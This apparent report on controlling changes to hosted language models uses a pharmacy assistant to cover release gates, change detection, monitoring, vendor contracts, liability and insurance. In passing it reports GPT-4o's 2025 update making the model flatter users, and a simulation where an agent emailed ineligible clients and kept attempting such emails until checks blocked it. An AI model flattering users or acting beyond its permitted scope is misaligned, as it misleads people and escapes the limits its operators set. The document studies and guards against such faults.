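A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts of the plan: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol.

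Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it every year on images from newer scanners. The protocol might require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans, with no more false alarms than the previous version. If a new version finds only 94%, the maker cannot release it under the plan, even if it is better in other ways.

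The maker chooses the test before it knows the result, and the test takes place before any patient depends on the new version. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A plan would have helped only if it had included one, so this approach works best for faults the maker can anticipate.

It also assumes that the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that builds a device on a hosted model and calls it by an alias cannot describe the developer's changes in advance. It would have to pin a snapshot and treat each move to a new snapshot as a planned change that must first pass the protocol's tests. The AI Act's exemption for changes that a provider determines in advance has the same limitation. Even a pinned model would remain exposed to unplanned faults in the developer's servers, like those that affected Claude in 2025.

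## How can a deployer detect and contain a change?

Under the FDA's change control plans, a manufacturer writes its test before it changes the device. A deployer can do the same for a language model without asking a regulator, but it also has to prepare for unannounced changes it did not choose.

### Recording and pinning

The pharmacy chain's assistant consists of a model, standing instructions, settings, any leaflets it searches and the code that trims long conversations. A change to any of these can alter the answers, so the chain first needs a register of every part, with its version, supplier and date. For the model, the register should include both the name the chain requests and the name the server returns. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. If OpenAI later pointed gpt-5.6 at another model, the chain could not detect the change from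 a log of requested names alone.

The chain should then replace its alias with a snapshot. Pinning the model this way doesn't freeze the whole system, but a new version will reach customers only when the chain adopts it, and the chain can run the old and new versions side by side. It still has to test the new version before switching. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Model optimization*, behaviour changes between snapshots, and firms that build on the models "must constantly measure and tune" performance. If the chain never retested, it would have trouble explaining why it ignored its supplier's advice.

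*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, ranks changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of change. If the warfarin warning disappears after both have changed, nobody can tell which change removed it. It therefore recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. The chain would test the new model with the old prompt, then the old model with the new prompt, and then the new model with the new prompt.

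### Rules, risk categories and release gates

*Test Before You Deploy*, the April 2026 proposal by Chishti and colleagues, has three parts. The first is a *production contract*, an internal document rather than an agreement with the supplier, which lists rules for the model's behaviour, each with a measurable threshold. The second is a regression test made up of fixed requests, grouped by what could go wrong. The third is a *compatibility gate*, which compares the result for each group with its threshold. If any group falls short, the gate blocks the new version until someone has reviewed it.

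Their example is an assistant that writes database software. The gate might require more than 95% of database tasks to pass, every structured output to be valid and no security test to fail. Suppose each group has 100 tests. The old version passes 96 database tests and every test in the other two groups. The new version passes every database and structured-output test but only 97 security tests. The total rises from 296 to 297, but the gate blocks the new version because it fails three security tests.

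The pharmacy's contract might begin like this:

| Risk category | Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combinations | Give the warning | At least 99% of runs |
| Emergencies | Tell the customer to call an ambulance | At least 99.5% of runs |
| Doses | Match the chain's approved reference | At least 99% of runs |
| Shop information | Match the published opening hours | At least 95% of runs |

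A wrong opening time wastes a customer's trip, and the chain could reasonably accept a few more such errors in return for faster answers, but it should not accept more missing warnings. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a method for comparing deployed systems, formalises this distinction. It subtracts the expected cost of failures that have a price, such as a mistaken refund, from the value the system delivers. For severe harms it instead sets a maximum probability, and no gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding it.

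To test their framework, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts for login code, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Newer models were not always better. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that the prompt had not requested. Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. A single average score could have hidden these faults, which supports testing by category.

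The trial gives much less support to the gate itself. The researchers ran everything by hand through a website that gave no fixed version numbers, and they chose their thresholds by intuition. They also did too few runs to detect rare faults reliably. A fault that affects one answer in five would go undetected in three runs about half the time and in five runs about a third of the time. Chishti and colleagues list the right number of runs as an open question.

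*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) offers some evidence from a system under development, whose developers used a gate with three outcomes (promote, hold or roll back) for four weeks before release. The gate marked two versions for rollback, and a later analysis confirmed that both were severe regressions. The "hold" outcome is useful because a test often does not settle whether a version is good enough.

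### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a new version passes 300 tests for interaction warnings without a failure. If it omitted the warning in 1% of conversations, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but a rate just under 1% remains possible.

The chain needs far more tests to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%. It has to decide how often it will accept a false alarm, conventionally 5% of the time, and how often it wants to detect a real rise, conventionally 80%, which statisticians call the test's *power*. The number of tests it needs for each version is then roughly

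*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. With rates of 1% and 2%, *n* is about 2,300. The fault that injured the customer on warfarin was much larger. If the failure rate had risen from 1% to 20%, about 40 tests of each version would have been enough.

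A small rise in the failure rate still matters in a large service. Suppose the chain has 50,000 conversations a month, across all its shops and medicines, that call for an interaction warning. A rise from 1% to 2% means 500 more failures a month, and a comparison based on 300 tests of each version would usually miss the rise.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If the chain asked about warfarin and ibuprofen 2,300 times, it would learn a lot about that pair and nothing about any other. If it spread those questions over 100 pairs of medicines, it could ask about each pair 23 times and see how any rise in failures is distributed. If the warning disappears completely for one pair and the other 99 stay at a 1% failure rate, the overall rate is about 2%. That average could be mistaken for a slight decline across all pairs, but the separate results would show that all 23 runs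 failed for one pair.

Testing many categories separately creates more false alarms. If a gate tests each of 20 independent categories at the 5% significance level, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one will fail at least one category about 64% of the time. A sensible response to a narrow failure is to hold the release and run that category again with more tests. The chain should not keep repeating the test until the new version passes.

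In *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a test can pass, fail or be inconclusive, and an inconclusive result means that more runs are needed. If a pharmacy requires a failure rate below 1%, then 100 runs without a failure are inconclusive, because the true rate could still be about 3%.

Bhardwaj also shows that the cost can grow quickly for agents. Detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs of each scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 a run, the price for complex agents on expensive models, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's own experiments, 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the pharmacy could run 2,300 tests on each version for about $140 in total.

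The chain can save more by checking the results as they arrive. If the new version has omitted eight warnings in the first 30 runs, the chain has little reason to pay for the rest. A *sequential test* sets rules in advance for stopping early without raising the rate of false alarms. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it reduced the number of runs by 78%.

### Releasing to a few customers first

Prepared questions never cover everything customers ask, so after a version passes the gate, the chain can give it to 5% of customers and keep the rest on the old snapshot. The new version then handles about 2,500 conversations a month that call for an interaction warning. That is roughly enough to detect a rise in missing warnings from 1% to 2%. The rise would cause about 25 extra missing warnings that month, compared with about 500 if all customers had the new version.

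A large fault would appear much sooner. If the new version omitted one warning in five, the chain would see about 17 omissions on the first day rather than the one it expected. Software can count these omissions by finding conversations that mention two interacting medicines and checking whether the answer contains the warning.

A limited release depends on pinning, since an alias moves every customer to the new version at once. The new version should still pass the gate first, because the 5% are real customers and the chain shouldn't expose them to dangerous faults that it could have found with prepared questions.

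### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Ordinary monitoring software checks for error messages and slow responses, so it does not detect an answer that arrives on time but lacks a warning. Bajaj estimates that deployers take between a day and several weeks to notice an unannounced update by the developer, and recommends tracking the answers themselves, for instance their length, their similarity to earlier answers and a task-specific measure of quality.

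A cheaper method detects only whether the model has changed. At temperature 0, most short prompts always produce the same first word. For a few, the model scores two words almost exactly equally, and rounding decides which one appears. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one word appears much more often. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts *border inputs* in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. To find them, they send random short prompts three times each and keep any that produce more than one answer. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check.

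Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to another with 14 billion. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method is much cheaper than a regression test and, unlike the team's earlier method, does not require the supplier to return log probabilities.

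The method does not work everywhere, since the researchers found no border inputs on about a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched. It also works best at the lowest temperature, which not every customer can set. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, and earlier versions accept only the default for Claude's recent models. At higher temperatures, more prompts give varying answers, but each one is less sensitive to a change in the model.

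An alarm from such a detector is best treated as a reason to run the full tests now instead of next week. It does not show that the change is harmful. In laboratory tests, the method was still fairly good at detecting a change when researchers had fine-tuned a model on a single example, which would rarely matter to a customer. A move to different chips can also trigger an alarm. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the warfarin warning is intact, because the detector's prompts have nothing to do with medicines.

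Deployers need to interpret changes in test results. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions. They note that a share above zero is not necessarily a failure, since some answers may have improved. The measure also misses wording changes that don't affect the grade. Chishti and colleagues conclude that "detection alone is not governance", because someone still has to decide which changes matter and what to do about them.

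For the changes that matter most, the chain can repeat a small part of its regression test every day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as *change-point detection*, in which an earlier alarm generally means more false ones. Suppose the chain asks 100 questions a day, the normal failure rate is 1%, and an unannounced change raises it to 2%:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise | Extra missing warnings before the alarm |
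|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more failures in a day | About 13 days | About 3 days | About 50 |
| 4 or more failures in a day | About 54 days | About 7 days | About 120 |

Under either rule, a rise to 20% would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day. Methods that add up small excesses over several days are better at detecting small rises. Staff who get a false alarm every two weeks may start to ignore alarms, so the stricter rule is not necessarily safer.

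### Stopping, investigating and notifying

A chain that has pinned its model can return to the previous version by changing a line of configuration, as long as the old snapshot is still available and the register contains its prompt. This doesn't help if the fault is in the developer's servers. The chain then needs another model that has already passed its tests, a fixed warning on every answer about medicines, or a way to close the chat and send customers to a pharmacist. It should practise switching to its fallback beforehand, since an untested fallback may fail too.

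After containing the fault, the chain has to find its cause. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that engineers can reproduce a failure only if they control, replay or at least log the random elements of the run, and that current testing tools give them limited help. It also notes that prompts, tools, memory and outside systems all add variation. The pharmacy's log should therefore include the extracts the assistant retrieved and the settings in force, as well as the text of the conversation. This log is also the chain's main evidence if a customer sues.

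More urgently, the chain can search the log for conversations in which the warning was due but did not appear, and contact the customers it can identify, since some may still be taking both medicines. It should also tell the developer, whose other customers may have the same problem, and any authority the law requires it to inform. But a log that can identify a customer on warfarin is sensitive health data. Chaturvedi and colleagues believe a deployer cannot remove this conflict between traceability and privacy and has to manage it, for example by limiting who may read the log and how long the chain keeps it.

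### Who owns each step?

The accountability framework that Chaturvedi and colleagues published in August 2026 has four layers, each assigned to named parties. The developer and anyone who fine-tunes the model are responsible for the model's identity and origin. The application developer and the deployer are responsible for the instructions, document search, safeguards and logs. The deployer and its professionals are responsible for human review, and the deployer as a company is responsible for audits, incidents and compensation.

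Within the deployer, the framework calls for a named individual behind every override, configuration change and approval. It does not prescribe job titles. In the pharmacy chain, the work might fall like this:

| Step | Owner | Who may stop the release or the system | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the parts and pin the model | Head of software | Head of software | Dated register and configuration history |
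| Write the rules and thresholds | Chief pharmacist | Chief pharmacist | Signed rules, with reasons for each threshold |
| Test by category | Test lead | Test lead, until the gate decision | Every run, with version, prompt and time |
| Decide at the gate | Head of software and chief pharmacist together | Either of them | Decision, reasons and any exceptions |
| Release to a few customers | Head of software | Duty engineer or duty pharmacist | Share of customers on each version, and failures |
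| Monitor | Operations manager | Duty engineer or duty pharmacist | Alarms and the response to each |
| Roll back | Duty engineer | Duty engineer or duty pharmacist | Who stopped the system, when and why |
| Investigate and notify | Head of risk | Head of risk, who must also agree to a restart | Incident report, notices and changes made |

One person on duty should be able to stop the assistant at night without a meeting, because a delay could lead to an injury, which is worse than the inconvenience of an unnecessary stop. Restarting it can wait for a second opinion. The framework also calls for thresholds set in advance for measures such as how often the assistant declines to answer or a document search fails. When a threshold is crossed, the problem goes to a human reviewer, and if the reviewer cannot resolve it, the organisation opens an incident record.

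The framework is weakest in the deployer's dealings with the developer. The pharmacy chain can instruct its own staff, but it generally cannot compel the developer to announce an update. It can only choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. The framework also assumes that a person reviews each answer before anyone acts on it. The pharmacy's assistant has no such reviewer, so the chain has to use alarms, sampling and handover to a pharmacist instead. Chaturvedi and colleagues based the framework on published research, and nobody has yet validated it in a working deployment.

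### When a pinned version disappears

Pinning a model version postpones a change only until that version is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. The Opus 4.1 snapshot dated 5 August 2025 retired on 5 August 2026. Some cloud platforms selling the same models set their own retirement dates, so a deployer has to follow the schedule of the company it buys from.

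OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In practice, the dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the models they came from, so a chain that had fine-tuned one of these snapshots would have to repeat both its fine-tuning and its tests. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation tool, so a deployer has good reason to keep its test questions and past results in its own files.

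Sixty days is a short time for this process. The chain could run 2,300 tests in a day, but it would still have to review the failures, rewrite the prompt, test again and then spend about a month on a limited release. Starting to evaluate a successor when it appears would be safer than waiting for the retirement notice.

A deployer can lose access to a model without notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable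 5 returned worldwide at the start of July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

A deployer pinned to Fable 5 had no service for nearly three weeks, even though its version name was correct and the model had not changed. If it had already tested its product on Opus 4.8, it could have switched the same evening. Otherwise, it had to either use a model it hadn't tested or go without one.

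A pinned model can also behave differently while it remains available, as happened to some Claude customers in 2025 when Anthropic's servers misrouted requests. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the system described in compliance documents may not be the one that customers receive. The chain therefore has to keep running its daily tests even when it uses a pinned version.

### What human reviewers miss

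Many deployers rely on staff to read a sample of conversations. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 conversations a month in which an interaction warning was due. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%, the sample will contain two failures on average instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. There is also a 13% chance that it will contain none. Reading all 50,000 conversations at two minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, or about ten full-time staff. The readers would also find it hard to stay alert, since 49 out of 50 conversations would contain the warning.

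Sampling is still worthwhile because a pharmacist may notice a kind of fault that nobody wrote a test for, but its effectiveness is uncertain. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that few studies test whether human oversight catches harmful outputs, and that researchers rarely measure how often reviewers in real deployments overrule a system.

Some faults do not appear in any single output. In the simulation by Voroshilov, an agent at a small Hong Kong asset manager usually emailed ineligible people when its instructions were vague. Each email contained correct figures and was well written. A compliance officer who reviewed the messages one by one would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in who received them. The officer would have needed records of the agent's searches of the client database, which the firm did not keep.

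Voroshilov then added four controls to the version with vague instructions: a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a block on retrieving ineligible records, a log of what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, and a check immediately before each email. With all four, the agent never contacted an ineligible person, and in 13 of 15 runs it reached all 14 eligible clients. None of the controls needs a security team, which matters for a firm with 38 staff.

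When the agent had only the log and the final check, it tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run. The check stopped every attempt, but the runs took 38 to 51 steps instead of 19 to 25, and two of them reached no clients. Preventing the agent from seeing the wrong records took fewer steps than refusing its emails afterwards. For the pharmacy, a fixed warning rule outside the model has a similar advantage over rejecting answers that lack the warning.

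Voroshilov concludes that each control apart from the log was sufficient on its own. The published tests do not quite establish this, because none used the block on records alone or the statement of purpose without the final check. Voroshilov also claims in the paper's title that deployment practice, not the model's capability, determines whether an agent complies. Nearly all the runs used one model, so the study could not properly compare the effects of practice and capability. A repeat with GPT-4o consisted of two runs without controls, and both hit a step limit. Voroshilov, who discloses a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance, has released the code and logs so that others can check the work.

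The log did not change the agent's behaviour in any test, but it gave the firm more to show a regulator than the well-written emails alone. The firm could show what the agent had searched for, whom it had contacted and which emails the final check had refused.

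## How far can contracts and insurance shift the loss?

A complete log might prove that the developer's update removed the pharmacy's warning. Even with that proof, whether the chain could make the developer pay would depend mostly on a contract the chain accepted online, probably without negotiating the terms.

### What developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to their models on published standard terms. None promises that a model's answers will be accurate, and each normally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They differ more on notice of changes and on *indemnities*, which are promises to cover the costs the other party faces when an outsider sues it.

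The terms change too, so their dates matter. The OpenAI agreement in the table below is the version of 1 May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks online terms, a replacement took effect on 1 January 2026. The passages it quotes from the replacement include the same right to leave after a harmful update. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in November 2026, are undated, but in May ConductAtlas gave their effective date as 17 June 2025. For Google Cloud, this section uses the general terms from mid-2025 and the extra terms for generative AI from July 2026. Google Cloud's published list of changes shows no major revision of the liability clauses between those dates.

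| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | No warranty | Matches its documentation in all material respects | No general warranty |
| Notice of changes | None in the main terms | If an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a service or making an incompatible API change, with exceptions |
| Developer may end the contract without a reason | On 30 days' notice | Not during the agreed term | On 30 days' notice |
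| Usual cap on liability | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs and data, or forbidden uses | Claims about its application or content, or a breach of the agreement | Claims about its application and data, or forbidden uses |

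OpenAI's notice would probably not have helped the pharmacy. OpenAI has to send one only if its update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and a developer that releases a new version usually believes it is better, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. A customer that does receive a notice has five business days to decide whether to leave, and if it leaves, it must give thirty days' notice. If it has committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid part may fall due immediately. An exception covers customers who terminate "for cause", but it is unclear whether a bad update counts.

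Google's generous twelve months' notice covers only the loss of a service or a change that breaks customers' software. It doesn't cover an update that drops a warning about warfarin, because the API still returns an answer. Google Cloud also owes no notice if it replaces a service with a "materially similar" one, which could describe many new versions of a model. Google (2026) uses nearly the same clause in its terms for British public bodies, so even large buyers start from this wording.

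Anthropic states on a policy page that it gives sixty days' notice before retiring a model. Its terms do not list that page among the documents that make up the contract, so a customer might have trouble enforcing the notice period. Anthropic may also suspend the service when the law prohibits providing it, and accepts no liability for the consequences. A deployer that lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026 would therefore have had little prospect of compensation.

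Some terms may prohibit the pharmacy's project altogether. Google Cloud forbids customers to use its generative AI "for clinical purposes" or as a substitute for professional medical advice. An assistant that tells people whether they can take ibuprofen probably breaks this rule, and the chain would have to cover any resulting claim against Google, without a cap. Google's general terms also ban uses in which a failure could be expected to injure someone, and ConductAtlas reports that Google extended this ban to AI agents in October 2026.

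OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are milder. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment, but it leaves compliance with health law to the customer. Anthropic requires its customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently, so a pharmacy that complied would have to tell people to check its advice elsewhere.

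### What has changed since 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023). It was responding to the argument that the draft AI Act needed to regulate only the end of the supply chain, because deployers with legal duties would buy only from developers that gave them guarantees.

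The institute found no such guarantees. All five developers supplied their models "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. Most also limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price paid. (The review's table shows this limit for four developers, but its text includes all five.) Anthropic's indemnity was the widest. It required business customers to cover Anthropic against almost any claim related to their access, even if they had kept to the terms.

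The indemnity that customers give Anthropic is now much narrower, and Anthropic gives them one in return. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes the company's announcement that it would defend API customers against copyright claims from 1 January 2024. OpenAI has instead widened the indemnity it receives on one point. Under its older *Business Terms*, customers covered claims about their inputs, but the 2025 version refers to "Customer Content", which the older agreement defined as inputs and outputs together. Some of the differences since 2023 arise because the institute examined OpenAI's general terms of use and not a separate agreement for businesses.

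The new protection for customers has large exceptions. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's product, as many applications do. It also does not cover injuries. The institute's finding still holds on accuracy for the three developers in the table.

### The firm in the middle

An application developer often has to promise its customers more than its supplier promised it. Suppose a firm builds a medicines assistant on a rented model and sells it to 40 pharmacy chains. The chains can choose between several sellers, so they insist that the firm accept liability of up to £500,000 to each of them. The firm pays the model's developer £200,000 a year, and the developer's total liability to the firm is capped at that amount. If an update removes a warning from the assistant's answers at every chain and each chain claims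 £50,000, the firm owes £2 million but can recover at most £200,000.

The firm could offer the chains the same terms it got from its supplier, known as *back-to-back* terms. But the chains would then carry the risk, and the larger ones would probably refuse. The Future of Life Institute concluded that small firms lack the bargaining power to change a developer's terms and may not know how much risk they are accepting. That seems right for a firm this size, although anyone can easily work out the cap by reading the liability clause.

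Developers have a serious argument for these caps. A developer charges the same for a thousand words of poetry as for a thousand words about blood thinners, and often cannot tell which it is selling. If it accepted unlimited liability, it would have to raise its prices for everyone, and customers with low-risk uses would pay for accidents in high-risk ones. A pharmacy that deploys the model knows what its assistant does, so it can test more, buy insurance, or send difficult questions to a pharmacist.

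This argument is weaker for unannounced updates. All three developers exempt their intellectual property indemnities from the twelve-month cap, presumably because those claims depend largely on training data that the developer chose. The developer also chooses when to update a model, and it can announce an update without knowing how any customer uses the model. It could accept a higher cap for losses from unannounced changes without having to answer for every use. None of the three developers' standard terms include such a cap.

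### The pharmacy's claim against its supplier

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 150,000 conversations a month and the model costs a penny per conversation. The chain pays the developer £1,500 a month, or £18,000 a year. After the customer's bleeding, the chain has these losses:

| Loss | Amount | Can the chain claim it from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to the customer | £150,000 | Perhaps |
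| Legal costs | £60,000 | Perhaps |
| Investigation and repairs | £10,000 | Perhaps |
| Profit lost while the assistant was closed | £40,000 | No |
| Total | £260,000 | £18,000 at most |

The chain would recover 7% of its loss at best, and it would first have to identify a contractual promise that the provider broke. Anthropic's terms contain no promise about accuracy or stability that the chain could rely on. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, but if it warns there that an alias moves to newer versions, moving the alias doesn't break that promise.

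Pinning has a legal advantage here as well as a technical one. If the chain had called a snapshot that the documentation described as fixed, and the developer had changed the snapshot's weights anyway, the chain could argue that the service no longer matched its documentation.

All three developers exclude lost profits and "consequential" losses, so the developer would next argue that the customer's compensation is consequential, and the chain would argue that it is the direct result of a missing warning. This dispute would make little difference, because the legal costs and repairs alone exceed the cap.

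OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, which roughly means an extreme lack of care. That might cover a developer that did nothing for months after receiving dozens of reports of missing safety warnings, but probably not one that only failed to announce an update.

A cap based on fees can also change while the potential loss stays the same. If the injury happens a month after launch, the cap is only £1,500, because that is all the chain has paid. If the developer later halves its prices, the cap halves too, but an injured customer's hospital treatment costs the same.

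### What a contract cannot do

The cap in the developer's terms binds the companies in the supply chain, but not the injured customer, who never agreed to those terms. A customer who can prove a claim against the developer may therefore collect the full £150,000 from it. The Product Liability Directive also bars companies from excluding their liability to victims.

The contract may still decide which company bears the cost in the end. In *Thompson v T. Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, and the driver's carelessness killed a man. The victim's widow recovered damages from the firm, which then recovered them from the company that had hired the machine, because the hire contract made that company responsible for the driver. English law forbids a business to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, but the Court of Appeal held that this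 rule protects victims and does not stop two businesses from agreeing who pays.

An indemnity like OpenAI's could also leave the chain paying for an update it did not make. If the customer sues the developer and wins £150,000, the developer could recover that sum from the chain because the claim relates to the chain's application. The twelve-month cap does not limit this indemnity, although the chain's own claim against the developer is capped at £18,000.

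The pharmacy chain would have some defences. English courts are reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the developer's own negligence unless the wording is clear, as the House of Lords held in *Smith v South Wales Switchgear* (1978). Google's indemnity also has an exception for claims that arise from combining one side's technology with materials that side did not supply. Combining a pharmacy's software with Google's model seems to fit this exception, although Google would surely dispute that. Colorado has gone further and banned certain indemnities by statute.

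If the chain pays the customer first, it can ask a court to make the developer share the cost. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows this in England when both companies are liable to the victim for the same damage. The court divides the cost according to what is "just and equitable", given each company's responsibility. Suppose it finds the developer 40% responsible for the £150,000:

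| Effect of the contract | Developer's share | Chain's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | £60,000 | £90,000 |
| The cap limits contribution | £18,000 | £132,000 |
| The chain's indemnity covers the whole claim | £0 | £150,000 |

The Act allows all three results because it preserves contractual indemnities and clauses that regulate contribution. A contribution claim against the developer also requires proof that the developer was liable to the customer, which is likely to be harder to establish in English negligence law than under the Directive. The Directive also lets a small software firm and a manufacturer agree in advance that the manufacturer will not seek contribution from the firm.

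A court can sometimes strike out the cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a limit in one side's standard terms has to be reasonable. The court considers the parties' bargaining power and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss. A small pharmacy chain that had no chance to negotiate would have a fair argument that the cap is unreasonable. But the Act may not apply, because Anthropic's terms for British customers choose Irish law and arbitration in Dublin. Irish law restricts such clauses less tightly when a business buys a service. German courts review standard terms between businesses quite strictly, but only if German law governs the contract.

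### Clauses worth asking for

A deployer with some bargaining power can ask for better terms before it signs. These would have been the most useful to the pharmacy:

| Clause | What the developer would promise | Effect in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | To serve the named snapshot unchanged for 12 months | The update does not reach customers, or the chain has a clear breach to sue on |
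| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of changes to weights, filters or instructions, or 24 hours in an emergency | The chain reruns its tests in time |
| Test results | Results for the exact version it serves, including tests on which it got worse | The chain knows what to test first |
| Incident reports | A report within two days of learning of a fault that affects safety messages | The chain contacts customers sooner |
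| Exit | No penalty for leaving, and 90 days' access to the old version | The chain has time to test another model |

These clauses are worth little in court if the old cap still applies. A developer that broke its promise of notice would owe the chain at most £18,000. The chain should also ask for a higher cap on losses from unannounced changes, perhaps £1 million, and for its own indemnity not to apply where the developer caused the fault. If the chain can get only one clause, it should probably choose notice, because notice can prevent an injury.

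Developers negotiate with some customers. A separately signed version overrides Google Cloud's online terms, and Anthropic allows signed amendments. A national bank that spends millions a year can presumably negotiate such changes. A pharmacy chain that spends £18,000 probably can't, though it could buy through a larger firm that has negotiated its own terms. If the chain ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would control updates but have hardly anyone to sue if the model itself were faulty.

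The EU's Data Act gives customers in the European Economic Area a right to switch cloud services, which they do not need to negotiate. Google Cloud's terms allow about ten weeks for the switch, which either side can extend, and Google charges no switching fees. The pharmacy could take its data, settings and software but not Google's model, so it would have to test a new model from the beginning.

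### What an insurer will pay for

General liability insurance normally pays when a business accidentally injures a customer, and older policies rarely mention AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broad version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for the last of these. If an American pharmacy's policy contained the broad exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for the customer's bleeding. The narrower exclusion would not affect that claim, but it could exclude one like the Munich publisher's.

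Because the exclusions are optional, two pharmacies with the same assistant may have different cover. Each has to read its policy's endorsements, particularly at renewal. Insurers are understandably cautious, because one update to a popular model could cause claims against thousands of businesses at once. Shops seldom burn down on the same day, so an insurer can spread the cost of fires across many customers.

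Specialist firms such as Armilla and Testudo sell cover for AI risks. What triggers payment matters most to a deployer of an unstable model. A liability policy pays when somebody makes a covered claim against the deployer, whether or not the model has got worse. Performance cover, which the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018, pays when a measured result falls below an agreed level. Armilla's policy, launched with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, combines the two by paying for claims that arise because an AI system performed worse than expected.

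Such a policy can cover deterioration, but whether it pays depends largely on what it measures. Suppose the pharmacy chain's insurer pays only if the share of acceptable answers falls below 95%. The assistant has 1.8 million conversations a year, and about 1,000 of them concern warfarin and painkillers. If 200 of those lack a warning about the combination, the overall share falls by about 0.01 percentage points, so the insurer owes nothing. The chain would need a separate threshold for warnings about dangerous combinations, like the one in its own release tests.

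Insurance that covers only a deterioration in a model's performance might not pay for losses from a constant fault. If the assistant had never warned about a certain pair of medicines, for example, its performance would not have fallen. An ordinary liability policy without an AI exclusion might pay in that case.

To set a starting level, the insurer needs test results from before the policy begins, and it may want its own experts to run the tests. Using those experts could conflict with the supplier's terms. Google Cloud lets customers benchmark its services but does not let them authorise a third party to do so. Testing the pharmacy chain's finished assistant is arguably not benchmarking Google's service, but the chain would be wise to get written permission first.

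Under the Insurance Act 2015, a British business must give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk before it buys a policy. A chain that knows its assistant uses a moving alias should disclose this, or the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse payment. The policy may also require the chain to retest after every model change. If the chain ignored that condition and someone was injured because the warning was missing, the insurer would have a strong reason not to pay.

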